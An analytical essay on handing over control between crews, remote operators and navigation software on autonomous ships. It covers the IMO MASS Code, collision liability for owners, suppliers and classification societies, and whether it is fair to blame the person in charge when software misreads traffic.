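Many ships will have more than one person who could take over. In *Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism*, Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025) studied ships of the IMO's second degree of autonomy, which are remotely controlled but have seafarers on board. They found that the rules for passing control between the shore operators, the navigation system and the crew were ambiguous. They reviewed guidelines for autonomous ships and surveyed captains and researchers. From the review, they identified 11 situations in which control should switch, suggested which person or system should take over in each, and ranked the situations by priority.

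A fixed order of priority prevents the operator and the crew from each assuming that the other has responded, but it doesn't ensure that whoever has priority understands the traffic. If the connection to shore fails while an operator is steering the ship through an encounter, the crew has to take over without the operator being able to explain their analysis. To prepare for this, the ship could store a short, current description of the situation that the crew could read without the connection. The proposal also rests on guidelines and expert opinion, so simulator tests would be a sensible next step.

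Lynch (2025) points out in a doctoral thesis, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, that remote operators also lack the physical cues they would have on board and depend more on the technology. An operator ashore has to learn from a display that the ship is rolling or that it is raining, which an officer climbing to the bridge would feel and hear before seeing a screen.

Lynch describes the operator's job as mainly supervising automated systems and monitoring transitions of control. In earlier research, she finds seven factors that affect decisions in teams of people and automated systems: decision support, trust, transparency, teamwork, the allocation of tasks, accountability and situation awareness. She then uses interviews and methods for predicting errors to develop principles for design and training, including ways to help operators form correct expectations of the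 automation and recover a ship after a fault. Because she applied the methods before such systems and their users existed, designers can use her principles to decide what to test, but not to determine how well a handover would work.

### What the incoming person has to know

Ships already have rules for handing a watch from one officer to another. Under the STCW code, relieving officers must first satisfy themselves about matters such as the ship's position, course and speed and any expected dangers. They may not take over until their eyes have adjusted to the light, and if a manoeuvre to avoid a hazard is under way, the handover must wait until the manoeuvre is complete.

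These rules are poorly suited to an emergency call to an empty bridge. On a dark night, an officer coming from a lit cabin may need ten minutes or more to gain full night vision, which is longer than the average master in the survey takes to respond in total. The rule about manoeuvres depends on the outgoing officer being able to finish the manoeuvre, which a system can't do if it is calling because it can't resolve an encounter.

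For responsibility for the watch to pass properly, the incoming person needs to know at least:

- why the system has called, and whether it is asking for an evaluation or a takeover
- how much time is left before the ship has to act
- where the ship is, what it is doing now and what it will do if nobody intervenes
- which vessels and hazards matter, and which ship has to give way
- what evidence the system is relying on, and what is missing or doubtful
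- which equipment has failed, and who else has received the call.

In the crossing example, a bare alarm would display "CPA 0.54 miles". With a better message, the officer would learn that a ship 6 miles to the north-east is crossing from the right and will pass half a mile behind, that the officer's ship must give way, and that 15 minutes remain to begin a manoeuvre. The officer would also learn that radar and AIS data match on the other ship's course but that its type hasn't been confirmed on camera, and could then start by looking north-east. If the message contained only the system's conclusions, the officer would take over any mistakes in them when taking over the watch.

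Finally, both sides need a definite moment of transfer. *Towards a Vision of Bridge Zero* describes a workshop that emphasised that a system should recognise its limits early enough to give the crew good warning. An alert alone doesn't complete the handover, because the officer may be on the stairs, or on the bridge but still working out which echo is which. The system should therefore keep analysing the traffic and controlling the ship as well as it can until the officer explicitly confirms the takeover, just as a junior officer keeps the watch until the master says otherwise. The display should then show clearly who has control, and the ship should record the time of the confirmation and what the officer could see at that moment.

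## Who is legally responsible while the analysis is shared

A good handover record might show that a remote operator took control of a ship at 02:13 and that the ship hit a fishing boat at 02:14. It still wouldn't show who is legally responsible for the collision, because the word has at least four meanings in law:

- Having the task: it was this person's or system's job to identify the fishing boat.
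- Holding command: this person was the master at the time.
- Being liable to pay: this person or company has to compensate those who suffered the loss.
- Being open to punishment: a court can convict this person, or an authority can take away their licence.

A different party may be responsible in each sense. Software may have had the task of identifying the boat while the master held command from an office ashore. The shipowner might have to pay, and the operator might be prosecuted. Software can be responsible only in the first sense, because it cannot pay compensation or have a licence withdrawn.

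The autonomy scales specify who has the task, but not who is legally responsible. On a ship at Bureau Veritas' level A1, the system can analyse the traffic and people decide what to do. This division of tasks doesn't depend on where the master is, who owns the ship or what a prosecutor thinks. EMSA's two rules don't settle legal responsibility either. The first made the performing agent responsible for the outcome, and the later one made the supervisor responsible.

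The MASS Code uses "responsible" in two of these senses. It defines an agent as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions", and analysing information is one of those actions. It separately makes the master responsible for the safe operation of the ship. Software can therefore be responsible for the analysis and the master for the ship without contradiction. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, similarly distinguishes between the master's operational responsibility, the accountability of those who design or run the software, and legal liability.

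### The master under the MASS Code

The IMO's safety committee adopted the Code on 22 May 2026. According to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, but only where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for the ship's automated or remote functions. The IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. Nearly every provision uses "should", but a flag state that issues certificates under the Code can require compliance.

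Its central rule is that every such ship should have a human master with the means to intervene, whatever the mode of operation. The master is responsible for safe operation at all times. IMO adds several rules about who this is and where they work:

- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre.
- If there are crew or other people on board, the master should be on board too.
- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible for the ship at any moment.
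- An incoming master should have enough time and information to understand the situation before taking over.

Under the second rule, a company that runs all the navigation from shore but keeps two technicians on board for the engine would also need a master on the ship. B ZERO's empty bridge complies because the master stays on board. Read literally, the rule would be broken by a crewless ship that picks up shipwrecked sailors, since it would then have people on board but no master. Under the Code's chapter on rescue, such a ship should let survivors talk to the remote operations centre, so the Code's drafters are very unlikely to have meant the rule to apply there.

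The third rule allows each ship only one master at a time, but a master ashore could still be in command of several ships when two of them get into difficulty.

### Remote operations centres and their operators

A remote operations centre should have a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Each ship's flag state is responsible for the certification, as DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) points out, so a centre with ships under three flags has to satisfy three administrations. Each ship should also have its own document stating the minimum number of qualified people. If a centre runs several ships, every flag state involved should approve the centre's plan for covering the watches. This should make it harder for a company to count the same operator towards the minimum for five ships unnoticed.

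The centre and the ship should both display clearly where control lies, and control should be possible from only one place at a time. These rules help to establish who had the task at 02:13.

Remote operators should be qualified to at least the standard of the STCW Convention, which governs seafarers' training. They also need training in remote operations and in the particular ships and equipment they will use. Crews and the operators they work with should practise emergencies together. When an operator renews a certificate, a flag state may accept experience at a remote centre in place of time at sea. An operator could therefore keep a certificate valid for years without going to sea, which might matter to a court that judges them by the standard of a competent seafarer.

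### Monitoring, alerts and intervention

The Code deals with analysis only briefly. An automated navigation system should continuously analyse the situation, project how it will develop, and make its information and "all analysis accessible as necessary". An operator should therefore be able to find out why the system ignored an object, although "as necessary" gives the designer wide discretion.

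People who manage the ship's operation should be able to understand the system's output, verify its decisions as appropriate, and override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls, so that it still works if the navigation computer freezes.

Alerts should explain a situation well enough for the operator to choose an action, and there should be only one alert per situation where practicable. The master should receive alerts at all times. At a centre with several ships, operators should be able to sort alerts by ship and pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. Alerts help only if the system detects that something is wrong. If it labelled a fishing boat as a buoy, it wouldn't detect the problem.

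Under the Code, crew and operators are also expected to "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, working from an advanced draft, finds this hard to reconcile with the idea of an autonomous ship and doubts that the Code permits any completely autonomous function. The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because under the final text a function is autonomous if it determines its own actions without human intervention "under specified conditions", and a person can be available without intervening. But "always" is difficult to reconcile with a crew that needs 20 minutes to wake up and reach the bridge, and a flag state that approves such a ship has to decide whether that crew counts as "able and prepared".

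The ship's systems should keep enough data for investigators to reconstruct a complete record of remote operations and automated decisions after an accident, and should keep it for at least 30 days. The ship's certificate should be accompanied by a summary of which tasks are assigned to people and which to machines. The software should be traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it.

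### What the Code leaves open

None of these rules determines who is civilly or criminally liable. Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026) notes that the Code covers functional requirements but not liability. According to Leite Neves da Luz, the Code also leaves open criminal liability, the responsibility of states under international law, and to whom the software's conduct is attributed.

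The international code could still influence liability indirectly. A court deciding whether a shipowner took reasonable care will consider what careful shipowners do, and the code is an obvious place to look. An owner who gave operators 30 seconds to take over would have trouble arguing that "ample time" was an unreasonable requirement. Leite Neves da Luz sees the main danger as a "capability gap", in which somebody is formally in charge but lacks the information, time or authority to do the job.

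IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a plan to start work on a binding version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's report of the committee, several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that it was ambitious but kept it, accepting that it might have to change.

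Before then, governments and companies are meant to report what they learn from using the voluntary Code. The group ran out of time in May to design this "experience-building phase" and left it to the committee's next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so there is no outcome as of early December. Leite Neves da Luz wants the phase to test failed overrides, poor connections and software updates that change who does what, which would be more informative than counting voyages without accidents.

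A different IMO body, the Legal Committee, handles liability. IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025) reports that the committee revised its own road map for autonomous ships in March 2025, and Intercargo (2026) lists autonomous ships among the topics of the committee's April 2026 session. For now, courts have to apply rules written for ships with people on the bridge.

### Collision regulation 2

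The most important of these is Rule 2 of the collision regulations. Under this rule, nothing in the regulations exonerates "any vessel, or the owner, master or crew thereof" from the consequences of neglecting the regulations or any precaution required by good seamanship or the special circumstances of the case.

The rule mentions the vessel because in many countries a claimant can sue the ship itself and have a court hold it in port as security. This helps a fisherman who does not know which company employed the operator or wrote the software.

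Rule 2 doesn't set the amount of compensation, and liability under it requires neglect. But it prevents the owner from using compliance with the letter of the regulations as a defence when the crew overlooked an obvious precaution. A crewless ship isn't held to an easier standard, since the MASS Code requires compliance with the collision regulations and gives automated ships no privilege over conventional ones.

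The list of people in Rule 2 is getting out of date because it omits remote operators, software suppliers and classification societies. A court could decide that a remote operator who steers the ship is part of its crew, but this is less clear for someone on standby who works for another company. Parties not on the list can still be liable under other laws.

### Owners and the people they employ

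The owner is most likely to pay. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, and the owner usually has insurance and an asset that a court can seize. Under the UK's Pilotage Act 1987, the owner and master remain liable for how the ship is navigated even where the law compels them to take a pilot. A court could well decide that they also remain liable when they rely on navigation advice from software.

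Liability is less clear if everybody was careful and the software still made a mistake. The nearest precedents concern mechanical failures. In *The Merchant Prince* (1892), a ship hit an anchored vessel after its steering jammed. The English Court of Appeal held that the owners had to either identify the cause and show that they couldn't have avoided the accident, or list every possible cause and show this for each one. They failed because they knew that a new steering chain was prone to stretching.

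This test would be hard to pass with image recognition software. The owner might show that the camera worked and the software was up to date, but not why the software identified an object as a buoy. If the company had records of similar mistakes, it would be in much the same position as an owner who knew about the chain.

Owners can usually cap their total liability at an amount based on the ship's size. Under the international convention on limitation, they lose this cap only if they personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that such a loss would probably result. One unexplained misreading wouldn't meet this standard, but a manager who had read ten reports of fishing boats labelled as buoys and still told the crew to rely on the labels would be more likely to meet it.

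The convention extends the cap to the ship's manager and operator and to people for whose acts the owner is responsible. This probably protects a remote operator whom the owner employs. It may not protect an independent software supplier, which could then face a larger claim than the owner.

Remote operators and officers rarely pay much themselves, but they can lose their livelihood or their freedom. Under the UK's 1996 collision regulations, the owner, the master and "any person for the time being responsible for the conduct of the vessel" are each guilty of an offence if somebody breaks the rules. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine. The accused has a defence if they can show that they took all reasonable precautions. An operator steering by remote control fits the quoted description well. One watching a summary of eight ships might argue that the system was responsible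 for the conduct of the vessel, but the law can't punish a system, so a prosecutor would probably look for a person to charge.

The UK has rules for small remotely operated boats. Its Workboat Code, which has legal force, applies to vessels under 24 metres and has covered those with nobody on board since 2023. MCA's *MGN 703*, a guidance note on training, gives the Code's definition of a remote operator, which includes the master. When the agency wrote the note, it was still developing national standards for certifying remote operators. A person ashore can therefore be the master, but the rules don't specify who pays for a collision.

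Another difficulty is which country can prosecute. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, after a collision on the high seas, only the flag state or the accused's state of nationality can bring proceedings against the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". Suppose a Philippine citizen in a Scottish centre operates a Liberian ship in mid-Atlantic. If the operator counts as being in the ship's service, Liberia or the Philippines can prosecute, but the UK can't, even though the operator never left Scotland. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* lists centres outside the flag state among the topics the group had to consider.

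### Suppliers and classification societies

A supplier normally has a contract with the shipyard or the owner. After paying the fishermen, the owner could try to recover the money by showing that the system didn't perform as promised. But the supplier might have promised only that the system would detect objects above a certain size, not that it would classify them correctly, and the contract might limit the supplier's liability to the price of the equipment. Whether the owner recovers the money could depend more on these clauses than on maritime law.

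The fishermen have no contract with the supplier, so they would have to show that it was negligent or that its product was defective. One wrong label doesn't prove negligence, since no classifier is perfect. Negligence would be much easier to show if the supplier had trained its software on harbour scenes and never tested it on small wooden boats.

A classification society is less directly involved in an accident because it approved the system but didn't choose the route or keep the watch. English law has tended to protect societies from claims by third parties. In *The Nicholas H* (1995), a surveyor from the society now called ClassNK let a cracked ship sail on with temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords held that the society owed no duty of care to the cargo's owners.

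*The Nicholas H* was about lost property. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. Injured fishermen would rely on *Perrett*, and the classification society would rely on *The Nicholas H*. The fishermen would still have to show that the surveyor was careless, and a certificate for a system with a known error rate doesn't promise that the system will never make an error. French courts have gone further. In 2012, France's highest court upheld the conviction of the Italian classification society RINA over the *Erika* oil spill.

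### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes it easier to claim against a supplier. It counts software as a product, and an injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the product's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers are also liable for defects they introduce through updates.

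However, the directive covers only part of the damage in a collision at sea. Individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, injury and damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes.

| Loss in the collision | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Injury to a fisherman | Yes |
| A fishing boat used only for work | No |
| A boat that its owner uses for both fishing and family trips | Yes, if the owner is an individual |
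| Damage to the cargo ship | No, if a company owns it or it is used only for work |
| The faulty navigation system itself | No |

The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Systems already at sea generally remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product under it. The claimant also needs a court that will apply the law of an EU country, which is not guaranteed if the ship, the supplier and the collision are all outside the EU.

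### A fishing boat read as a buoy

Suppose a cargo ship is making 12 knots on a clear night. A 12-metre fishing boat ahead has its nets out and the correct lights on, but it doesn't transmit AIS and nobody aboard is keeping a lookout. The ship's system labels the boat as a buoy and plans to pass 150 metres away, which would be fine for a buoy. The boat moves across the ship's track, and the ship hits it. The boat sinks and two fishermen are injured.

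Rule 18 requires a ship under power to keep out of the way of a vessel engaged in fishing. The cargo ship didn't, and a competent lookout would have seen the boat's lights. The fishermen would have a strong case against the cargo ship's owner however the analysis was divided between crew and system. They wouldn't need to prove which of the two misread the boat if they could prove that somebody on the ship's side should have recognised it.

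Many countries apply the 1910 convention on collisions, which divides liability according to fault. If the court puts 80% of the fault on the cargo ship, the boat cost £300,000 and the ship suffered £50,000 of damage, then

cargo ship's owner owes 0.8 × £300,000 = £240,000

fishing boat's owner owes 0.2 × £50,000 = £10,000

and the cargo ship's owner pays the difference of £230,000. Under UK law, the injured fishermen can claim the whole of their compensation from the cargo ship's owner, who can then recover 20% from the owner of the boat.

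How the analysis is shared matters much more when the officer, the owner and the supplier argue among themselves over who is responsible. The table shows what each would try to prove.

| Arrangement | Officer or operator | Owner | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent analysis | Kept a proper lookout and treated any disagreement as a danger | Gave the officer time for a full watch as well as the comparison | The officer's own lookout should have found the boat |
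| Checking | Compared the label with the view or the radar before accepting it | Made checking possible, with training, time and original data | Explained which boats the system tends to misread |
| Dividing the work | Identification was the system's job, and nothing suggested an error | Considered the risk of a wrong label and had a safeguard against it | The system met its specification, or somebody used it outside its limits |
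| Taking turns | Answered any call promptly and acted reasonably in the time left | Set sound limits for the envelope, with calls early enough to act on | The system recognised those limits and called when it should have |

With independent analysis, the officer is in the weakest position, because they had to identify the boat by eye regardless of the system's output. If the record shows that the officer entered "fishing boat" and changed it to "buoy" after seeing the system's list, the officer had doubts and, under the collision regulations, should have acted on them. If the officer never saw the boat, the system's mistake is hardly an excuse, because the officer was supposed to work without it. The owner could still claim against the supplier, but the supplier would answer that the system was sold only as a second opinion.

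If the officer's job was to check the system, the main evidence is likely to be how quickly they approved its plan. An approval four seconds after the plan appeared suggests that nobody looked out of the window. The officer might reply that it was the sixtieth plan of the watch and that the company had also given them paperwork to do. That could shift much of the blame to the company and might let the officer keep their licence. The fishermen's compensation wouldn't change, since the owner pays in either case.

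When the system identifies objects and the officer predicts what other crews will do, neither job includes checking the identification. Here the system had identified the object as a buoy, which has no crew, so the officer had nothing to predict. The task allocation summary would be the officer's best evidence, but it describes only who had the task, and a company can't use it to cancel the ship's duty to keep a lookout. A prosecutor could still ask why the officer didn't notice the lights through the bridge windows. The owner is more exposed to liability than with independent analysis or checking, because it chose an arrangement that didn't assign anyone to look at the object again.

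In the last arrangement, the system is in charge and an operator ashore is on standby. The system has labelled the boat a "buoy", so it doesn't call the operator. At 02:13 the boat is close enough to set off a proximity alarm, and the operator takes control and turns the wrong way. English courts have long made allowances for such mistakes. In *The Bywell Castle* (1879), the Court of Appeal declined to blame a ship for a wrong order given just before a collision, when another ship had put it in extreme danger. The operator could argue that one minute was not "ample time".

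The owner would then have to defend the whole arrangement, in which no person kept a lookout until 02:13. Rule 5 requires a lookout by sight and hearing, and whether cameras and microphones can satisfy it without a person is largely untested in court. The flag state's approval and the class certificate would help to show that the owner had been careful, but neither permits a breach of the collision regulations.

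The master has command in all four cases, even while asleep or responsible for another ship, but that doesn't automatically make them guilty or liable to pay. They would have to show that they gave clear standing orders, checked the envelope before departure, and responded to any alert. The classification society would have to show that its surveyor followed its rules and tested what the certificate covers. The fishing boat's owner would have to prove the loss and explain the missing lookout. Whether it is fair to blame a person for the system's mistake is a separate question.

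Much of this depends on data that may no longer exist. Under the 1910 convention, claimants normally have two years to bring a case, but the MASS Code's minimum retention period for ships' logs is only 30 days. After a serious collision, investigators will secure the data from it. But logs that would show the system mistaking fishing boats for buoys on five earlier voyages, when nobody was hurt, could be deleted before the fishermen bring a claim.

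## Whether the person in charge can fairly be blamed for the machine's misreading

A court can order a shipowner to pay for a sunken fishing boat without deciding whether anybody deserves blame. Blaming someone means judging that they should have acted differently. That judgement can end an officer's career even when an insurer pays the whole claim, so its fairness matters separately from legal liability.

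One argument holds that shared analysis leaves blame in the wrong place:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a misreading only if they could have known about it and could have acted in time.
2. While a person and a system share the analysis, the person often knows only what the system shows.
3. So when the system misreads the traffic, it is often unfair to blame the person in charge.
4. Nobody else could have known about the misreading and acted in time either.
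5. So either the blame falls on someone who doesn't deserve it, or nobody is to blame.

### What the person could have known

Most people accept that blame requires knowledge and control, but the person in charge may have had both long before the accident. People blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel for setting out exhausted, even though a sleeping driver can't steer. Similarly, a master who ignored three earlier reports of fishing boats labelled as buoys may have had no way to spot the misreading at 02:13, but already knew enough to put a person on lookout.

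Some arrangements give the person in charge evidence beyond what the system shows. An officer on the bridge has a window and a radar, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had several instruments that could have exposed the wrong position. Someone with such evidence and enough time to check it could have known about the misreading even if they didn't look, but an operator ashore who receives only a diagram of labelled ships could not. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2025) points out that sending more information ashore, such as the vibrations a crew would feel, takes bandwidth, which is scarce at sea.

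Albrecht and colleagues also describe "rubber stamping", in which an operator approves the system's decisions but lacks the expertise or time to assess them. They compare it to pressing a button whenever a light comes on. It would be unfair to blame this operator for the system's misreading, but fairer to blame one who had the time and skill to check and approved out of habit. The record might show the same four-second approval in either case.

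In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how much choice people need in order to feel responsible. They asked 274 people, presumably with little drone experience, to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions each time, but for some participants the software blocked all but four, two or one as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two didn't differ significantly from those with six.

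An officer who receives a single plan to approve is in a similar position to the participants with one action, who could reject it but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. A system that offers two routes might make the officer feel more responsible, but blaming the officer wouldn't be any fairer if both routes came from the same faulty analysis.

### Whether anybody else could have known

The computer scientist Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), accepts the argument's conclusion for machines that learn. In his account, a person is responsible only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine describes in the operating manual how it will behave, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control and responsibility. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible.

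Matthias illustrates the gap with two versions of a vehicle on Mars. In one, a technician on Earth steers it into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. In the other, the vehicle has learned from its own experience which terrain is easy to cross, and it drives into the hole by itself. The technician gave no such command, and the programmer can reply that the vehicle acquired the crucial data on Mars.

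This example doesn't apply well to a ship's image classifier that stays the same between updates. The supplier can test such a classifier on thousands of pictures of fishing boats before selling it. Matthias objects that a neural network is hard to inspect even after training, because testers can only infer from its behaviour what it has learned. But testing the classifier's behaviour may be enough to discover that it often mislabels small wooden boats at night.

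He also argues that a known error rate doesn't rule out a particular error, and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. This sets the standard too high, because people can deserve blame for taking a risk even if they couldn't predict the exact accident. If a company knows that its software mislabels one fishing boat in 50, and sends the ship through fishing grounds without assigning anyone to check the labels, it is knowingly endangering the fishermen.

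The claim that nobody else could have known is therefore the weakest part of the argument. It holds only for errors that reasonable testing wouldn't have revealed and that occurred even though everyone was careful. For these errors, it seems acceptable to say, as Matthias does of the sandstorm, that nobody is to blame and that a wider group shares the cost, as shipowners already do through insurance. The fishermen would still be entitled to an explanation. Matthias himself counts being able to explain one's actions as one meaning of responsibility, alongside being open to blame.

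In a note on software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the software is meant for places without an expert, and where one is available, nobody would need the software. The argument that ship software saves labour has a similar weakness, but a ship with a competent officer on the bridge may still benefit from a second analysis.

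### How blame falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that blame usually falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

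One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift. When the nose was very high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid and the warning started again. US news reports focused on the pilots, although the manufacturer already knew about icing in these sensors and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

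Elish also criticises how authorities certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. The same could happen at sea if a flag state approved a takeover time that operators couldn't meet.

Elish's examples don't show that the operators were blameless. She accepts that the Air France pilots at first had enough information and time to recover. In another case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to recognise her. Uber's software had also disabled the car's own emergency braking. The safety driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. The driver may have deserved some blame but still have carried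 more than her share.

Operators don't always get the blame. Elish describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that displayed an error suggesting it hadn't delivered a dose when it had. Some technicians repeated the treatment, and patients received massive overdoses. Investigators had months to examine the machine before the accidents became public, and they blamed the software. Good evidence of what operators could have known may therefore protect them from blame. Elish studied public perceptions, mainly in the US, so her work doesn't establish how a court or a maritime investigator would treat a ship's officer.

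Experiments give some support to both sides. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a mistake by a two-member team at a bank, such as discrimination against loan applicants, without learning which member had caused it. They rated the human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, apparently because they saw the AI as less autonomous. Even participants who imagined themselves as the human member assigned that member more responsibility when the other was an AI.

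By contrast, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites earlier research in which people assigned less responsibility to humans as vehicles became more automated, though they still assigned some. The results are compatible because the bank studies varied who the partner was, while the vehicle research varied how much the machine did. Together they suggest an operator may be most exposed to blame while the work is shared, before the machine has clearly taken over. None of these studies involved ships, and a bank employee's imagined mistake is very different from a collision.

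### Why masters answer for other people's work

Sailors can reply that masters have always answered for work they didn't do themselves, and that they accept this when they take command. Ross Macfarlane of the group MASSPeople told the marine engineering institute IMarEST (2024) that responsibility currently "always comes back to the master".

This tradition is a good reason to require the master to explain what happened, but a weaker reason to blame them. If a third officer misreads the radar while the master is asleep, the master should explain the standing orders and why they trusted that officer with the watch. Blame is fair if the orders were careless or the officer was obviously unfit. If the master prepared well and the officer made an unpredictable mistake, the master can answer for the ship without having done anything wrong.

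Accepting command is also a weaker reason to blame the master if they don't know what they are accepting. A master who joins a ship without being shown the software's known weaknesses hasn't knowingly agreed to answer for them. The same applies to an operator who agreed to look after three ships and now has eight.

Masters traditionally also had considerable power over the people whose work they answered for. They could question or train a look-out, or put somebody else on watch. The table compares this with a master's power over software that classifies objects.

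| What the master may need to do | With a look-out | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Question a report | Ask what lights they saw and how sure they are | Open another layer of the display, if there is one |
| Learn how they tend to go wrong | Watch them work for a few weeks | Read the supplier's test results and keep notes |
| Train them | Correct them on the spot | Report the error and wait for an update |
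| Replace them | Put somebody else on watch | Switch the function off, if the crew can do without it |
| Share the blame | Hold them to account for carelessness | Look for a person at the owner or supplier |

Unlike a human look-out, software doesn't get tired, and an error on one ship can serve as a warning to every ship with the same version. But the supplier and the owner can collect those errors, retrain the software or withdraw it much more easily than the master can. They have something like the power a master traditionally has over a look-out, so they should take most of the blame if the software is unreliable.

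Shaw, a contributor to IMarEST's *Human element on autonomous vessels*, attributes every accident on a crewless ship to human error by people such as its designers, builders and owners. That is an exaggeration, because some accidents happen even when everyone has taken reasonable care. But people still decide what a crewless ship's cameras can detect.

Knowing about a weakness in the software changes what an officer can fairly be blamed for. Suppose the officer knows it has labelled two fishing boats as buoys since midnight. The officer can't retrain it, but can look out for small boats and warn the master. An officer who carries on as before deserves some blame if it mislabels a third boat, much like a master who keeps relying on a look-out they know to be unreliable.

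### Matching responsibility to ability

*Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) upholds a condition that Flemisch and colleagues proposed in 2012: ability, authority, control and responsibility should match. Ability includes skill as well as resources such as time. Authority is what a person may do, control is the influence they actually exert, and responsibility is what they must answer for. In short,

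ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

and whoever has more control should carry more of the responsibility. The symbols only express an order, because nobody can measure ability and responsibility on the same scale.

The table applies the condition to a person who approves the system's plans without access to the raw radar, and to a remote operator who watches eight ships.

| | Checker without raw radar | Operator with eight ships |
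|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can read the plan but can't tell whether it ignores a boat | Can handle one difficult situation at a time |
| Authority | May reject any plan | May take control of any ship |
| Control | Approves or rejects what the system has worked out | Very little until a ship calls |
| Responsibility | Answers for every approved plan | Answers for all eight ships |

Throughout the watch, the checker is responsible for more than they are able to do. The company could narrow this gap by giving them the radar picture and time to study it, or by no longer holding them responsible for boats that the plan leaves out. Removing their authority to reject plans would also narrow it, but the ship would lose a safeguard, and the MASS Code expects people to be able to override the system.

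For the operator, the mismatch comes and goes, because their ability may be sufficient all night until two ships need help at once. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* describes a remote master in charge of several ships. That person would also have to spot any error that a navigation system doesn't detect itself.

In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) consider people badly suited to this kind of monitoring. They warn against automating two crew members' jobs and asking one operator to watch both systems. An operator who rarely does the job by hand will also be out of practice when a system needs help. Their paper is about warships, which also face battle damage, but the loss of practice applies equally to cargo ships.

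Matching sometimes means giving the machine more authority. Because human abilities are limited, Inagaki and Sheridan question the common rule that a human must always have final authority. If a collision is 30 seconds away and the operator is attending to another ship, an automatic turn may be safer than waiting, and it would be unfair to blame the operator for that turn.

However, a company could satisfy this condition by giving the operator hardly any ability, authority or responsibility and holding nobody else accountable for the analysis. The company therefore has to give any responsibility it takes from the operator to someone who controls the design, the staffing or the decision to use the system.

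### What the remedies would change, and what they would cost

Bureau Veritas asks for a written division of roles. If it covered each function, it would show before an accident whether anyone has the job of rechecking an object identified as a buoy. EMSA's tables can also give each operator a number. If "Remote Operator 1" appears in the rows for several functions, an assessor can ask whether one person can do all that work.

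A company may assign work on paper that nobody can do. A line such as "the operator verifies all labels" could set the operator up to take the blame for the system's errors before the ship has sailed. Defining autonomy by responsibility, as Myhre and colleagues propose, would have the same weakness. A simulator test with planted errors would show whether operators can do the work assigned to them, but it takes time, and the company would need to repeat it after major software updates.

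Logs of what the system concluded and what the person saw would help to distinguish an operator who couldn't have noticed the boat from one who didn't look. Investigators can establish that the screen showed "buoy" for six minutes and that no camera image was open, even if *Hey, if you're here, who's steering the ship?* (Yale Review of International Studies) is right that it becomes technically impossible to recover the sequence of decisions by which a neural network steered a ship into a collision. They don't need to understand every calculation for that. Leite Neves da Luz similarly argues that an explanation needn't reconstruct every step if it lets people judge whether an output is reliable. If the ship has kept the images and the software version, investigators can also run the software again.

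Investigators can't tell from a log whether the operator noticed what was on the screen, and recording every click may feel like surveillance. A log that records only the operator's mistakes could also make blame less fair. Investigators would need the supplier's test results, earlier error reports and the company's staffing decisions as well.

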